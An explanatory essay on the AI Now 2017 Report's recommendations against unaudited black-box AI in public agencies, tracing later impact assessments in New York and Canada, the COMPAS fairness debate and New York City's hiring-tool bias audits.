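# The AI Now 2017 Report and its ten recommendations

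## What is the AI Now 2017 Report, and what does it recommend?

The *AI Now 2017 Report*, by Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), is a survey of research on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), with ten recommendations at the front. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published it on 18 October 2017. The recommendations concern how organisations should test, monitor, document and staff AI systems. The first, which drew most of the attention, is that public agencies responsible for areas such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, meaning systems that no outsider has reviewed or validated.

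Alex Campolo and Madelyn Sanfilippo, both of New York University, wrote the report with Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, the two founders of the AI Now Institute. Whittaker also worked at Google Open Research, and Crawford at Microsoft Research. Andrew Selbst, of Yale's Information Society Project and the research institute Data & Society, edited the text with Solon Barocas of Cornell University. Campolo's name comes first in the citation, but the AI Now Institute (2017) described Crawford and Whittaker as lead authors in its press release. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, supported the work.

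Two of the four authors worked for companies of the kind the recommendations address, and Microsoft Research lists the AI Now 2017 Report among its own publications. The report shows little sign of deference, at least to Google. It says that efforts to remove gender bias from Google's ad settings had failed, and it cites the official censure of Google's sister company DeepMind over British patient records. A reader might worry more that a fair number of the legal and technical papers it surveys are by Crawford, Selbst or Barocas, which makes it more a statement from one active part of the field than a neutral survey.

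In July 2016 Crawford and Whittaker co-chaired the first AI Now Symposium with two offices of the Obama White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Economic Council. A first report followed that year. The 2017 report drew on a second symposium and an expert workshop. By then Donald Trump was president, and the authors no longer expected the administration to support ethical frameworks for AI. That may explain why none of the ten recommendations names Congress, the White House or a regulator, even though the authors write in a later chapter that responsibility for better outcomes "falls squarely on creators and regulators".

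### A year's research under four themes

Campolo and colleagues reviewed other people's work, mostly from the preceding twelve months, and ran no experiments of their own. The 191 footnotes cite journal articles, working papers and a good deal of journalism. They grouped this material under four themes: labor and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance.

On labor, the AI Now 2017 Report focuses less on whether robots will take everyone's job, a question widely covered in newspapers, than on the software already used to hire, watch and manage people who still have jobs. It says researchers had neglected this use. It also cites estimates of automation's effects. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that about a third of the activities in 60 percent of occupations could be automated, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put American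 job losses to robots between 1990 and 2007 at 360,000 to 670,000.

Uber is the AI Now 2017 Report's main case for recommendation 4, on workplace management. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who studied the company by listening to its drivers, found that drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see the passenger's destination, so they could not avoid short, unprofitable trips. Uber also knew from behavioural economics that taxi drivers tend to set a round earnings target and stop when they reach it. Its own data showed that its drivers soon dropped this habit and worked when demand was high. Uber wanted cars on the road in slack hours too, so it sent drivers messages that they were close to a target when it suited the company to keep them driving. The report argues that an employer with enough data on each worker can find out what that worker responds to, and no longer needs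 a theory of workers in general. The employer also designs the software, so it settles conflicts of interest in its own favour without bargaining. The mechanism is plausible and the Uber evidence is specific, but how far it extended beyond Uber was a guess in 2017, as was the report's remark that there may be many more such experiments.

The chapter on bias traces unfair results to sources including unrepresentative training data (the examples from which a system learns), the assumptions of the people who label that data, and the narrow range of people who build the systems. The chapter on rights covers the state's use of technology, including risk scores in bail and sentencing, police body cameras, databases used by American immigration officers, and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Its most interesting passage describes how South Africa's apartheid government,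 with IBM's help, built a population registry between 1967 and 1983 that classified people by race. The project had constant technical trouble and the government eventually abandoned it, but the historians Paul Edwards and Gabrielle Hecht argue that it still "worked" politically because it made racial identity a routine instrument of government.

That argument goes further than any of the ten recommendations. Testing and auditing can reveal that a system makes mistakes, or makes them more often for some people than for others, but they don't help when the system's purpose is the problem. If anything, a registry of this sort would have done more harm if it had passed its tests.

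The last chapter, on ethics and governance, criticizes AI codes of conduct for relying on companies to adopt them voluntarily, and recommendation 10 is based on that criticism. Most of the ten recommendations come from the chapter on bias. They don't mention autonomous weapons or specifically address privacy or a universal basic income, though the report discusses all three. They also leave out a proposal by Selbst, the co-editor, that the law should require an impact assessment, so that those who build or buy a system must state their value judgements before using it.

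### What counts as AI, and what counts as bias

The AI Now 2017 Report notes, quoting the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, that the field has never agreed on a definition of AI. The report deliberately defines it widely, as "a broad assemblage of technologies", from early rule-based systems, in which programmers write the rules by hand, to deep neural networks, which adjust very large numbers of internal settings to fit examples. This definition covers a simple points formula that a court uses to score defendants as well as a face-recognition network, so an agency cannot avoid recommendation 1 by arguing that its formula is too simple to be AI.

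Engineers usually call a system a "black box" when people cannot follow its inner workings. Under recommendation 1, the AI Now 2017 Report includes the "unreviewed or unvalidated use" of pre-trained models, systems licensed from vendors and processes that an agency has created in-house. By that test, a one-page formula is a black box if no outsider has checked it, and a neural network may not be one if outsiders have. The report is not fully consistent about this. Elsewhere it stresses that working out why a system reached a given decision is hard and sometimes impossible, so a reader could understandably think that "black box" meant an incomprehensible machine.

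The AI Now 2017 Report defines "bias" more carefully, separating its statistical meaning from its legal and everyday one. In statistics, bias is a systematic error in an estimate. Selection bias, for instance, arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to be sampled. The report's example is a program that has learned to recognise faces from pictures of one racial group and is less accurate when applied to a more diverse population. In law and ordinary speech, bias means prejudice, a judgement based on preconceptions instead of an impartial look at the facts. The American Constitution guards against it with the right to an impartial jury and equal protection under the law.

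Campolo and colleagues use "bias" in the second, broader sense, and warn that some people have an interest in keeping the discussion to the first, which sounds more neutral. They add that the two are rarely separate in practice. The face-recognition program's errors, for example, fall mostly on people whom the sample left out, and those people are treated worse once an institution acts on the program's output. But another of the report's examples shows that a system can be biased in the second sense alone. A lender's model might predict risk very accurately from records that reflect past discrimination, so the lender makes more profitable loans while people in precarious positions go without. A statistician checking the predictions might find no error at all. Because measuring accuracy is not enough to find this kind of bias, recommendation 6 is needed, even though it can look like a plea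 for more sociology.

### The ten recommendations

The table gives each recommendation in one sentence, with the party to whom the authors address it.

| No. | Party addressed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core public agencies, such as those for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education | Stop using black box AI and algorithmic systems, and at a minimum open such systems to public auditing, testing and review. |
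| 2 | Companies | Before releasing a system, run rigorous trials to ensure that it will not amplify biases and errors, and publish the methods and results. |
| 3 | Companies | After release, keep monitoring how the system works across different contexts and communities, and answer to the public for the findings. |
| 4 | Nobody named; researchers and policymakers by implication | Do more research and make more policy on AI in hiring, human resources and the management and monitoring of workers. |
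| 5 | Nobody named for the standards; social scientists and measurement researchers for the study of existing datasets | Develop standards for tracking where training datasets come from and how people build and use them, and examine existing datasets for hidden bias. |
| 6 | Nobody named; bias researchers by implication | Extend research on bias beyond technical fixes, and draw on experts in each field where AI is in use. |
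| 7 | Nobody named | Create strong standards for auditing AI systems in real-world use, and revise them periodically. |
| 8 | Companies, universities, conferences and others in the AI field | Publish data on how many women, minorities and members of other marginalised groups take part in AI research and development. |
| 9 | The AI industry | Hire experts from outside computer science and engineering, and give them power over decisions. |
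| 10 | Nobody named | Back ethical codes for AI with strong oversight and accountability mechanisms. |

Half of the ten recommendations name someone who should act. Many of the others use passive wording that leaves this unclear: research "is needed", auditing standards "are urgently needed", and ethical codes "should be accompanied" by oversight. None of the ten is binding, because a university institute cannot compel anyone to follow them, but when a recommendation names a party, critics can ask that party a year later what it has done.

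None of the ten recommendations sets a deadline, threshold or penalty. The press release says that agencies should "immediately cease" using black boxes, but recommendation 1 itself gives no date. Recommendation 2 doesn't specify which groups a company should compare, how many people to include, or how large a gap in error rates should stop a release.

There was a decent reason to leave the numbers out. The AI Now Institute conceded in the release that nobody had yet developed standard methods for this kind of testing, and the report notes that adopting one definition of fairness may perpetuate a bias that another would catch. A threshold set in 2017 could easily have been wrong. But leaving the numbers out makes recommendation 7 very important, because an agency can hardly validate a system, or a company show convincingly that its trials were rigorous, without an agreed standard to test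 against. Writing the standard for systems in use is one of the jobs that the report assigns to nobody. It could have proposed a body to do this without committing to any number.

The recommendations all concern systems that people had already built or were about to release. Whittaker defended that choice in the press release, objecting to "a tendency to focus on the distant future" in talk about the risks of AI. Whittaker named no opponents, but probably meant those who worried, as many did by 2017, that machines far more capable than people might one day escape human control. The release instead cites software that courts were using and a hospital model that had missed a major risk factor in pneumonia patients. Present systems are easier to study because an investigator can collect their errors and count them. But the two concerns may not compete, since trials before release and audits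 by outsiders would help with both, and the AI Now 2017 Report does not argue that the distant risks are unreal.

Reporters wrote mostly about the first recommendation. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can’t Explain AI’s Decisions It Shouldn’t Use It* took "black box" to mean largely deep learning, and described the authors as asking agencies to phase out such systems until people understood them better. Sample (2017), in the Guardian's *Computer Says No*, wrote that the institute wanted agencies to "ban" them. Wired, in the passage that appears in AI Now Institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*, stayed closer to what the authors meant by "black box", which was a system closed to outside scrutiny. It also reported Crawford's view that it can be possible to disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code.

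## What would ending black-box AI in public agencies mean, and what came of it?

Recommendation 1 covers pre-trained models, vendors' systems and in-house formulas, and each would pose a different problem for a reviewer. Someone else chose the training data for a pre-trained model, so the agency's staff may not know what examples it learned from. A vendor may refuse to let reviewers inspect its product. No vendor can block the review of an in-house formula, but the people who wrote it may have left no record of why they chose its weights.

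Agencies acquire some systems without buying them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a framework that the AI Now Institute published six months after its report, describes how the data-analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant. Recommendation 1 concerns the use of a system, regardless of how the agency acquired it, so it would apply to these cases too.

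To comply, an agency would first have to know which systems it was using, and many did not. Students and faculty at the University of Maryland sent public-records requests to all fifty states about algorithms that score criminal defendants. Reisman and colleagues report that the replies varied so much that the group could hardly compare states, and that the students sometimes had to explain to officials what a criminal justice algorithm was.

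### A ban, a pause or a condition

Recommendation 1 opens with an apparent ban on black box systems, which core public agencies "should no longer use". In the AI Now Institute's press release, Whittaker asked for something closer to a pause, with agencies stopping "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness". The recommendation ends with the condition that, "at a minimum", agencies should make the systems available for the public to audit, test and review, and should hold them to standards of accountability.

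Suppose a county court has licensed a risk score for bail hearings. Under a ban, the court would have to give up the score. Under Whittaker's pause, it would stop using the score until someone worked out how to test it, with no known end date, since the institute conceded that standard methods did not yet exist. Under the condition, the court could keep scoring defendants while outsiders examined the score, so some people would go to jail because of a score that later turned out to be wrong.

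The ban and the condition differ only when a system cannot be reviewed, either because the vendor refuses or because no one has a method. In that case, the ban means the agency has to do without the system. Once outsiders have properly reviewed a system, it is no longer a black box as the report uses the term, and the ban does not apply to it.

The best evidence of what the authors wanted comes from two of them, Crawford and Whittaker. In the 2018 framework, they and their co-authors recalled recommendation 1 as a call to end the use of "unaudited" black box systems. That word is not in the recommendation itself, but it supports reading the recommendation as a condition on use, which is also the most workable reading. In 2017 the authors did not address a weakness in this condition, which is that a system can be *available* for auditing for years without anyone auditing it.

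Reviewers would need less access to a system than the phrase "black box" suggests. Crawford had told Wired that an agency could disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code. Reisman and colleagues argue that for many systems a researcher can work from the inputs, the outputs and simple information about the algorithm, though they expect that agencies would often have to hand over training data or a record of past decisions. An auditor who has old scores and a record of what happened afterwards can count how often the scores were wrong for each group of people. The auditor may not be able to explain the pattern of errors from that count alone, and might need more information to do so.

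### The due-process argument

Recommendation 1 is based on due process, the principle in American law that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. This usually means telling people what the government is doing to them and giving them a chance to contest it. Crawford said, in the Wired passage on the AI Now Institute's site, that there should be "equivalent due-process protections for algorithmic decisions as for human decisions".

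Many American jurisdictions rated their schoolteachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System. In May 2017, Courthouse News reported that Houston's schools would have to face a lawsuit over their teacher evaluations. The teachers had not won, but their case could go ahead. Reisman and colleagues cite it when they argue that any sensible definition of an automated decision system should include such ratings. The complaint is understandable, because a teacher can ask a principal to explain a low rating and dispute the reasons, but when the rating comes from a secret formula, the teacher can't tell whether someone entered the wrong class list, let alone whether the formula is fair.

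Vendors often have a commercial reason to keep the formula secret, and courts have sometimes backed them. Campolo and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who documented courts expressly adopting trade-secret doctrine in ways that kept criminal defendants from asserting their rights at trial. The 2018 framework argues that a company may have a real interest in keeping some core parts of its product secret, but hardly in hiding the fact that an agency uses it, the purpose of the purchase, or the results of the agency's own assessment. Agencies should therefore write a secrecy waiver into the contract, covering at least any information about testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. The best time to ask is before signing, when the agency can still choose another vendor.

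Explaining individual decisions would not be enough, however. Reisman and colleagues cite New York's "stop and frisk" policing, in which over 80 percent of the people officers stopped were Black or Latino men. An officer could have given a plausible reason for any one stop, and the pattern would have been visible only when someone looked at the stops together. The example supports auditing, but it also suggests that opacity is not unique to machines, since the officers were people.

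### What if the black box does better than the judge?

One objection to ending black-box AI is that an opaque tool may make fewer mistakes than the official it advises, whose reasoning is also partly hidden. The AI Now 2017 Report itself cites evidence for this objection in a 2017 study by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others. The study showed that judges could use a machine-learning model to jail fewer defendants before trial, because it predicted future crimes more accurately. If that is right, a court that stops using such a model will jail some people it could have safely released.

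One reply is that predictions about jailed defendants can't be checked, because those defendants have no opportunity to commit a new offence. Anyone who claims that a model beats a judge must estimate what they would have done if released, and the result depends on how good that estimate is. Campolo and colleagues make a similar point about using reoffending to judge risk scores, since the scores influence who goes free.

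Another reply is that a more accurate score still leaves two hard choices open. The criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues, whom the report also cites, argue that accuracy and an even spread of mistakes conflict when groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs. Someone must decide how much of one to give up for the other, and if nobody reviews the score, that choice may be made without anyone noticing. Sandra Mayson, who writes on bail reform, asks what kind of risk could justify locking up a person whom no court has convicted, when dangerous people in the rest of society face no such restraint.

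Medicine provides another reason to inspect how a model works. A study at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center brought to light the pneumonia model that the AI Now Institute cited as a warning. A model can miss a major risk factor even if its code has no faults. If doctors treat one group of high-risk patients so intensively that most recover, the hospital's records will show few deaths in that group, and a model trained on them may rate those patients as safe to send home. Testing the model against the same records would not expose the error, because the model predicts them correctly. A doctor who could read the model's weights might spot it at once.

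A reviewer who sees only inputs and outputs could approve a dangerous triage model. This is the case for intelligible models, whose workings a person can follow. It goes beyond recommendation 1, which asks only for outside review. Where lives depend on the result, an agency would do well to ask for a model that is both intelligible and reviewed, or at least for proof that an intelligible one performs worse.

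The objection that judges also make errors succeeds against a permanent ban. It has some force against Whittaker's pause, because judges would keep making errors during it. It is a weak objection to the condition that models be audited. An audit is the way to find out whether a bail model outperforms judges, so the maker of a model that does should welcome one.

### From stopping systems to assessing them

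By 2018 the institute had moved from telling agencies to stop using black-box AI to telling them how to proceed. It took up the algorithmic impact assessment, a written account of a system's likely effects on people that an agency normally completes before adopting the system. Selbst had proposed this step in his work on predictive policing, but the ten recommendations had left it out. The 2018 framework cites both Selbst's work and recommendation 1, and Crawford and Whittaker helped to write both the framework and the 2017 report.

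Reisman and colleagues modelled the process on the environmental impact statement, which American federal agencies must prepare before actions that affect the environment. An agency would begin by publishing its definition of an "automated decision system", even if it believed it had none, so that the public could judge whether the definition was reasonable. Drafting one is difficult because a broad definition would include the spell-checker on a civil servant's computer, while one covering only systems that profile individuals would miss policing software that predicts crime by location.

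The agency would then disclose each system it used or planned to use, with its purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable. Next it would assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and say how it planned to address what it found. Finally, it would disclose a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system was running. The agency would have to complete these steps in this order before committing to the system.

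Members of the public could comment on the documents. If an agency hid a system, assessed it poorly or let a vendor claim too much secrecy, people could complain to an oversight body and, if the agency still refused to fix the problem, go to court. A successful challenge could keep the system out of use. The agency would repeat the process on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years, with a lighter version if little had changed.

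So a system can still be rejected under the framework, but someone has to challenge it. Recommendation 1 put the burden on the agency, which was to stop using a system unless it had opened it to review. Under the framework, once an agency has filed its documents, residents who object must show that the documents are inadequate or that the system does harm. Shifting the burden to residents is a real concession, but it may also be the reason a government could adopt the framework.

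Litman-Navarro, in *How to Create Socially Responsible Algorithms, According to A.I. Institute*, reported that AI Now aimed its advice at a task force that the New York City Council had formed that January to study the government's use of AI. The framework used the city's own contracting procedure as an example, placing the assessment before the contract is signed. The AI Now 2017 Report almost certainly did not start the city's inquiry, because the council testimony that Reisman and colleagues cite dates from 16 October 2017, two days before the report came out.

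### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government made the assessment compulsory. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a guidance page for officials. Under that wording, a department could keep using a formula from 2015 without reviewing it. Recommendation 1 and the 2018 framework both covered systems already in use, and agencies are least likely to have examined their older systems.

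*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which Corriveau wrote while on assignment to the Treasury Board Secretariat as an AI adviser, describes an online questionnaire that the official in charge of a project fills in. The questions include whether the system merely sorts files or makes whole decisions, whether the criteria leave room for discretion, and whether people can complain. Each answer raises or lowers the assessed risk under five headings, including the effect on individuals and businesses, the complexity of the system, and procedural fairness. The result is an impact level from 1 to 4, and the department's duties grow with the level.

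| Impact level | Duties |
|---|---|
| All levels | Publish the assessment before launch; test the data and the model for accuracy and bias |
| II and above | Also publish a peer review before launch |
| III and IV | Also leave the final decision to a human being |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states the duty to publish at every level, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a survey of the law on automated decisions, describes the other duties. An early draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, also proposed that level I systems should need no approval and that level IV systems should need specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

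The score therefore matters a great deal, and the department supplies the answers that determine it. A project scored at level I does not need peer review. Corriveau called the scoring "currently our greatest challenge" and thought neither of the two methods then under consideration was optimal.

The Canadian scheme resembles AI Now's. Corriveau's stated goals include building the government's capacity to evaluate its systems and opening them to public consultation and external review, and AI Now's policy goals include close equivalents. But Corriveau does not cite the institute, so any influence is undocumented. A later paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, credits the general idea to Selbst and to the 2018 framework, and describes Canada's version as "checkliststyle". The label fits because the Canadian process is built around a form that officials complete, whereas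 AI Now wanted an argument between an agency and the people it affects.

The government has revised the scheme several times. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the problems. Amendments in April 2023 extended the directive to internal government services and required departments to publish the assessment and the peer-review findings before launch. Consultation on a fourth review ran until January 2025. The directive remains part of federal practice, and the Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to familiarise themselves with it before they adopt AI.

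### Have the assessments changed any decisions?

Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the departments that have completed algorithmic impact assessments. Some departments were slow to do so, and Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, saw early signs that compliance might be a problem. A speaker on the Canadian assessment named broad awareness of algorithmic tools as its first benefit, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's transcript of an event on the lessons of such schemes.

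Awareness has some value, but it is a modest result for a compulsory process. To show that an assessment changed a decision, we would need to know what the department planned beforehand and what it did afterwards, which a published impact level does not reveal. Recent research has turned to what the public can learn. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines unequal accountability in the algorithmic system that sorts Canadian visa applications, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) studies what the government's public register of AI systems reveals, omits and obscures.

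The obvious weakness is that organisations assess themselves. An official who wants a project to go ahead has little reason to write down the best case against it. Corriveau lists as merits of impact assessments that they are evidence of due diligence and can limit an organisation's liabilities. These benefits may help persuade a cautious department to take part, but they also mean the department gains from completing the form even if nobody learns from it.

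Reisman and colleagues foresaw much of this. They warned that agencies could treat an assessment as a formality, and that in-house auditors could serve the people they audit. Outside auditors need to be paid, or their work becomes an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities. The framework suggests an independent, government-wide oversight body, like an inspector general's office, and funding for auditors. I think those suggestions matter more than the questionnaire if the aim is to find faults that the agency would prefer to overlook.

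Environmental assessment, the model for the idea, has failed in this way. In Corpus Christi, Texas, officials assessed a highway plan, but the process did not lead them to see the road as residents would, and they did not anticipate that it would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents won a settlement of several million dollars from the Federal Highway Administration.

Even a conscientious assessor can measure only what the form covers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that promises no more than a 10 percent gap in a face-recognition model's predictive quality between young Black women and older white men. The company can check that figure, but it doesn't capture the effects of repeated misrecognition on a person, including any financial loss. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*,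 call the process that produces such measures the "co-construction of impacts". People who help choose the measures influence which harms count, which is a strong reason to involve those affected before the agency writes the form.

Some of the repairs are mundane. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) published advice after a series of Dutch pilots of an assessment covering fundamental rights and algorithms. It advised better coordination when several municipalities use the same algorithm, and a clearer account of how the assessment relates to the many others that officials must complete. Reusing a neighbour's analysis would give a small town more time to examine how its own residents differ.

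Officials will miss other harms on any form they complete in advance. A witness before Canada's Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, distinguished foreseeable harms of algorithms from unforeseeable ones, and feared that the second group was "quite large". Scheduled reviews, which Canada's directive requires, help a little. Reisman and colleagues went further and wanted outside researchers to examine a system soon after launch, for example within six months, and to keep their access for as long as the agency used it.

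## How would pre-release trials and monitoring work, and what have they shown?

An impact assessment is mostly a forecast. The AI Now 2017 Report calls for measurements in recommendations 2, 3 and 7: trials before a company releases a system, monitoring once people are using it, and audit standards that would help outsiders judge how carefully a system was tested.

Recommendation 2 also asks companies to clearly label each version of their published methods and results. The labels matter because a retrained model is, for testing purposes, a different product. A hospital that reads a good result from March needs to know whether it is buying the model that was tested then.

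Monitoring would still be needed after a good trial, because the company chooses the trial's conditions. Campolo and colleagues describe mapping apps that send some drivers on indirect routes to spread traffic. The app can't tell if one of those drivers is rushing to hospital, and a trial that measured average journey times would miss the problem. People can also alter a system after its release. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) describes how the American immigration agency ICE modified its risk assessment software until it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody. Counting the recommendations would have quickly revealed this change, which a trial of the earlier version could not have caught.

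Besides setting no pass mark, the three recommendations leave open which measure of bias a company should use and who checks its work.

### Two measures of one risk score

COMPAS is a commercial risk score, made by the company Northpointe, that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Campolo and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of it as an example of how bias often comes to light only after a system is in use, through unequal outcomes.

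*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters used a public-records request to obtain the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as "higher risk". They searched criminal and jail records for new arrests within two years, which they treated as reoffending. The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants and the rates calculated from them.

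| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

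Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk COMPAS score, and ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. The rejoinder *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* argued that the reporters had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. The last row of ProPublica's own figures supports this defence, because defendants with higher-risk scores were roughly equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

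Both sets of figures can be right, because four quantities are tied together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as higher risk who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

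Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The score flags 350 of them, and since they must make up 60 percent of everyone flagged, it also flags 233 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 47 percent. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend. The score flags 210 of them and 140 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of 20 percent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders, but non-reoffenders in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged.

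A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 20 percent, but another measure would have to change. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the score would flag only 30 percent of that group's reoffenders. If it still flagged 70 percent, the PPV would have to rise to about 0.78, and a flag would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. As long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no trial can show equality on all three measures.

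The identity also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS false positive rates is associated with the difference in base rates. If Black defendants had reoffended at the white defendants' rate, with the same PPV and TPR as before, their false positive rate would have been about 27 percent instead of 45 percent. This doesn't prove the score is fair, because ProPublica could count only arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rate partly reflects policing.

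A company therefore shouldn't be able to pass a trial by choosing the one measure on which its system looks fair. Publishing the raw counts, as ProPublica did, lets outsiders calculate all the measures and find mistakes. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a data-processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The error also affected the predictive values, but it made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, which are less sensitive to the share of reoffenders in the data.

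The results also depend on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. ProPublica also cites a 2013 review of 19 risk-assessment methods by the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh. In most cases, they found only one or two American studies of whether a method worked, and the method's own developers had often done those studies.

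### Why monitoring is hard

Monitoring uses real outcomes instead of a trial's guesses, but it isn't necessarily easier, because institutions act on a system's output and this changes which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, when a court jails the defendants whom a score flags, no one can observe what they would have done if released.

The distortion can be large, and the score appears to perform better the more closely judges follow it. In the group above, the true false positive rate is 47 percent. If judges jailed nine in ten of the people flagged and released everyone else, only about 23 of the 233 people wrongly flagged would be free to show that the score was wrong. A monitor who looked only at released defendants would find a false positive rate of about 8 percent.

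In policing, the error can be in the opposite direction. Campolo and colleagues describe a study by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group of PredPol, software that predicts where crime will occur. The study found that if police in Oakland, California, had used PredPol, it would have recommended sending more officers to neighbourhoods of colour. More officers are likely to record more offences, so the next year's figures would seem to confirm the prediction.

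Better record-keeping won't supply the missing outcomes, because they never happened. An employer could, at little cost, interview a small random sample of the applicants its software rejected and see how many were worth hiring. A court can hardly jail or release people at random to test a score, but it could recover some of the missing evidence by comparing defendants with similar scores who came before stricter or more lenient judges.

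### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has also tried compulsory audits in hiring. In July 2023 it became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Recommendation 4 had asked for more research and policy on AI in workplace management, and warned that such systems might unintentionally reinforce bias in hiring and promotion. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trace the law to the city's own long and troubled efforts to make its use of algorithms more transparent, so the law's resemblance to recommendation 4 is not evidence that the report influenced it.

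The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. An auditor isn't independent if it has helped develop or use the tool, or if it has a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

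The city chose the impact ratio as its measure. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52 percent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44 percent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

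Calculating an impact ratio doesn't require knowing how well anyone would have done the job. This avoids the problem of unseen outcomes, but it also means the ratio can't show whether the tool chooses good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would get a very good ratio. The scoring version has another weakness. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median and still have very different chances of an interview.

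Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice may be discriminatory, but the city did not adopt it. With a strict cut-off, a single selection can decide whether a small group's ratio passes. In the city's own example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids such unstable figures but can leave the smallest groups with no figures at all.

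### What the audits revealed

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used the tools the law covers and others may have sent their notices by email.

Employers can also decide that the law doesn't cover them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed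 one.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 53 percent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that 96 percent of the ratios in an earlier, smaller set were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had twenty, each with an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, it would have at least one low ratio more than half the time. Whether a tool "passes" therefore depends heavily on which comparisons count. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men and women alone, so every tool would have passed a test of sex bias alone.

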